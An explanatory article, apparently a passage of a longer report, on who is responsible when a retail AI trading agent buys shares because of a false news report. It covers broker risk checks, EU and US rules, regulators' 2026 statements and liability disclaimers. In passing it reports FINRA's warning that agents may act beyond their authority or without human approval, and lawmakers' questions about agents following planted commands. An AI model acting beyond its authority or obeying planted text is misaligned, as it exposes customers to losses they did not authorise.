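The US rule generally requires the broker to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so an agent can't switch them off, whatever it reads. Since 2015, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has recommended that member firms test their trading algorithms and be able to disable them quickly.

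The Market Access Rule binds whichever broker sends the order to the exchange. Many US retail brokers pass orders to wholesale trading firms, so the company whose app the customer uses isn't always the one that applies the exchange checks.

The rule is useful against malfunctions. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million in its first case under the rule. Effective limits on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders long before the losses grew that large.

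### Why the Acme order passes every check

The Acme order looks nothing like Knight's, and even a broker that follows the rule perfectly would let it through. The order is for 320 shares, an ordinary quantity, at the current market price, and it is within the account's $20,000 of buying power. The agent sends it once, from an authorised account, for a share that the customer may buy.

An order to buy shares gives the broker the symbol, quantity and price, but not the reason for buying. If the customer connected an outside agent, the broker may never see the news the agent read. A law requiring brokers to check the reasons would also be hard to apply to people, who are free to buy shares because of a rumour or a hunch.

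The EU's testing requirement has the same limitation. A firm must check that its algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, but an agent designed to trade on news behaves as intended when it buys after reading about a large contract, even if the report is false. The regulation doesn't specifically require a firm to test its agent with false reports, though a careful firm could.

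Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, but this wouldn't help the Acme customer either, because $50 was the genuine market price.

If thousands of agents at one broker placed the same order, they might reach a limit on the broker's own exposure. But that limit protects the broker's finances, and the orders that arrived before it was reached would already have gone through.

A broker is more likely to catch the publisher than to recognise the false report. Someone who bought Acme shares before posting the report and then sold them to the agents would leave a suspicious pattern of trades. EU brokers must report suspected manipulation to regulators, and US brokers must report suspicious activity. Brokers' surveillance is often weak, though. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA found firms without procedures to identify patterns of manipulation,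 and a continued increase in small-company fraud that often uses social media scams.

### Do these rules bind a customer who runs an agent?

The Market Access Rule binds brokers, so a retail customer doesn't have to test an agent, monitor it or build an emergency stop.

The EU reaches the same result less obviously. Its definition of algorithmic trading covers any program that decides whether to place an order, or sets its price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. A language-model trading agent clearly fits this definition, but the duties fall mainly on investment firms. EU law generally exempts people who trade only their own money, unless they have direct access to a trading venue or use high-frequency techniques. Ordinary online brokerage doesn't count as direct access.

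The exemption also means less protection. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* compares Swedish savers who build their own agents with customers of Avanza Sigma, a service in which a licensed firm's algorithm picks shares. Avanza's customers get a suitability assessment, a complaints process and a firm that is responsible to them. Savers who build their own agents get none of these, and Sweden's financial regulator doesn't supervise their agents. The safer service, however, requires at least one million kronor, so only wealthy customers can use it.

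The US law firm Debevoise warns in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that a company that develops or operates an agent for other people could count as a broker, and therefore have to register with the SEC, if the agent does enough of the work of carrying out securities transactions. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot that a customer connects to an account has a stronger argument that it is not a broker than a company that builds and sells a product to place trades.

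### What had regulators said by late 2026?

At least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live accounts between January and June 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (2026), but no regulator had written rules specifically for such agents.

FINRA says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and limits on their actions. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore agents that execute trades, among other kinds, and states that the post creates no new requirements.

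FINRA also suggests that firms keep logs of the prompts and outputs of their own AI tools. Such logs could help trace a loss to a false report, but when a customer uses an outside agent, perhaps only the customer or the AI company has them.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that it was probably too early to tell how agents were affecting brokers, according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. In May, he said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

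It isn't clear who has deployed an agent when one company builds it, a customer connects it and a broker provides the account. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, and what liability AI developers bear. They also asked whether the SEC had required position limits or trade approvals, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, planted commands or social media rumours.

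elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by 13 August. The post notes that the letter was a request, not a subpoena, and that agencies often answer such letters late or privately. The missing reply is therefore weak evidence about what the SEC thinks, but it leaves brokers and customers without guidance.

On 23 October, the SEC published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* (2026), examiners will look at how firms monitor the AI they use in trading and whether their controls match what they tell investors. These priorities concern a firm's own AI, so they don't clearly answer the question about outside agents.

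The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent and what the agent is allowed to do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should also consider what liability they might take on by accepting an agent's instructions.

### Who pays for the $800?

Under the terms that US brokers published in 2026, the customer bears the loss. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared disclosures from several platforms and found that all put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades by connected agents, which Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit. Public makes its customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them, and Coinbase's customers take full responsibility for their trading. Finder is a comparison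 site, but Foster and Sherman's letter describes brokers' disclaimers in very similar terms.

Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. This could help a customer whose agent didn't follow instructions, but it would probably hurt the Acme customer's complaint, because it would show that the agent traded on news as instructed.

Investor insurance doesn't cover the loss either. The US Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a broker fails, but not money lost because a share's price fell. The EU's compensation schemes also apply when a firm can't return customers' assets. The EU's new product liability rules wouldn't help an investor much in a claim against the agent's developer. They cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not for purely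 financial loss.

The disclaimers have limits. US securities law voids any agreement to waive a broker's duties under that law, and EU courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts. If a broker ignored its credit limits or let an unauthorised person trade, the customer's acceptance of "all risk" might not protect the broker. But the Acme customer's broker may not have breached any duty.

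The answer could change when the broker supplies the agent, as Robinhood began to do a month after Finder's comparison. A broker would struggle to call its own agent a third-party tool, and Atkins's principle about deployed tools applies much more directly to that broker. If the agent's choice of Acme counts as a recommendation, US rules require the broker to act in the customer's best interest. In the EU, a firm that manages a customer's portfolio must assess whether its decisions suit that customer. Neither duty guarantees a profit, so the customer would still need to show that the broker was careless, for example by letting its agent spend most of an account on one unconfirmed report.

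Bankr's promise to repay the owners of its 14 breached wallets went much further than these terms. But the promise followed a particular theft, and it doesn't show that Bankr would repay a customer whose agent made a bad trade. A broker that promised to repay losses from false news would have to decide which trades the news had caused, and customers would have a strong incentive to blame false news for every losing trade.

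The Acme customer could still try to recover the $800 from the person who published the report. But that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and a lawsuit would cost far more than $800. If the SEC wins a case against the publisher, it can distribute the money it collects to harmed investors, though the customer would first have to show that the false report affected the agent's purchase.
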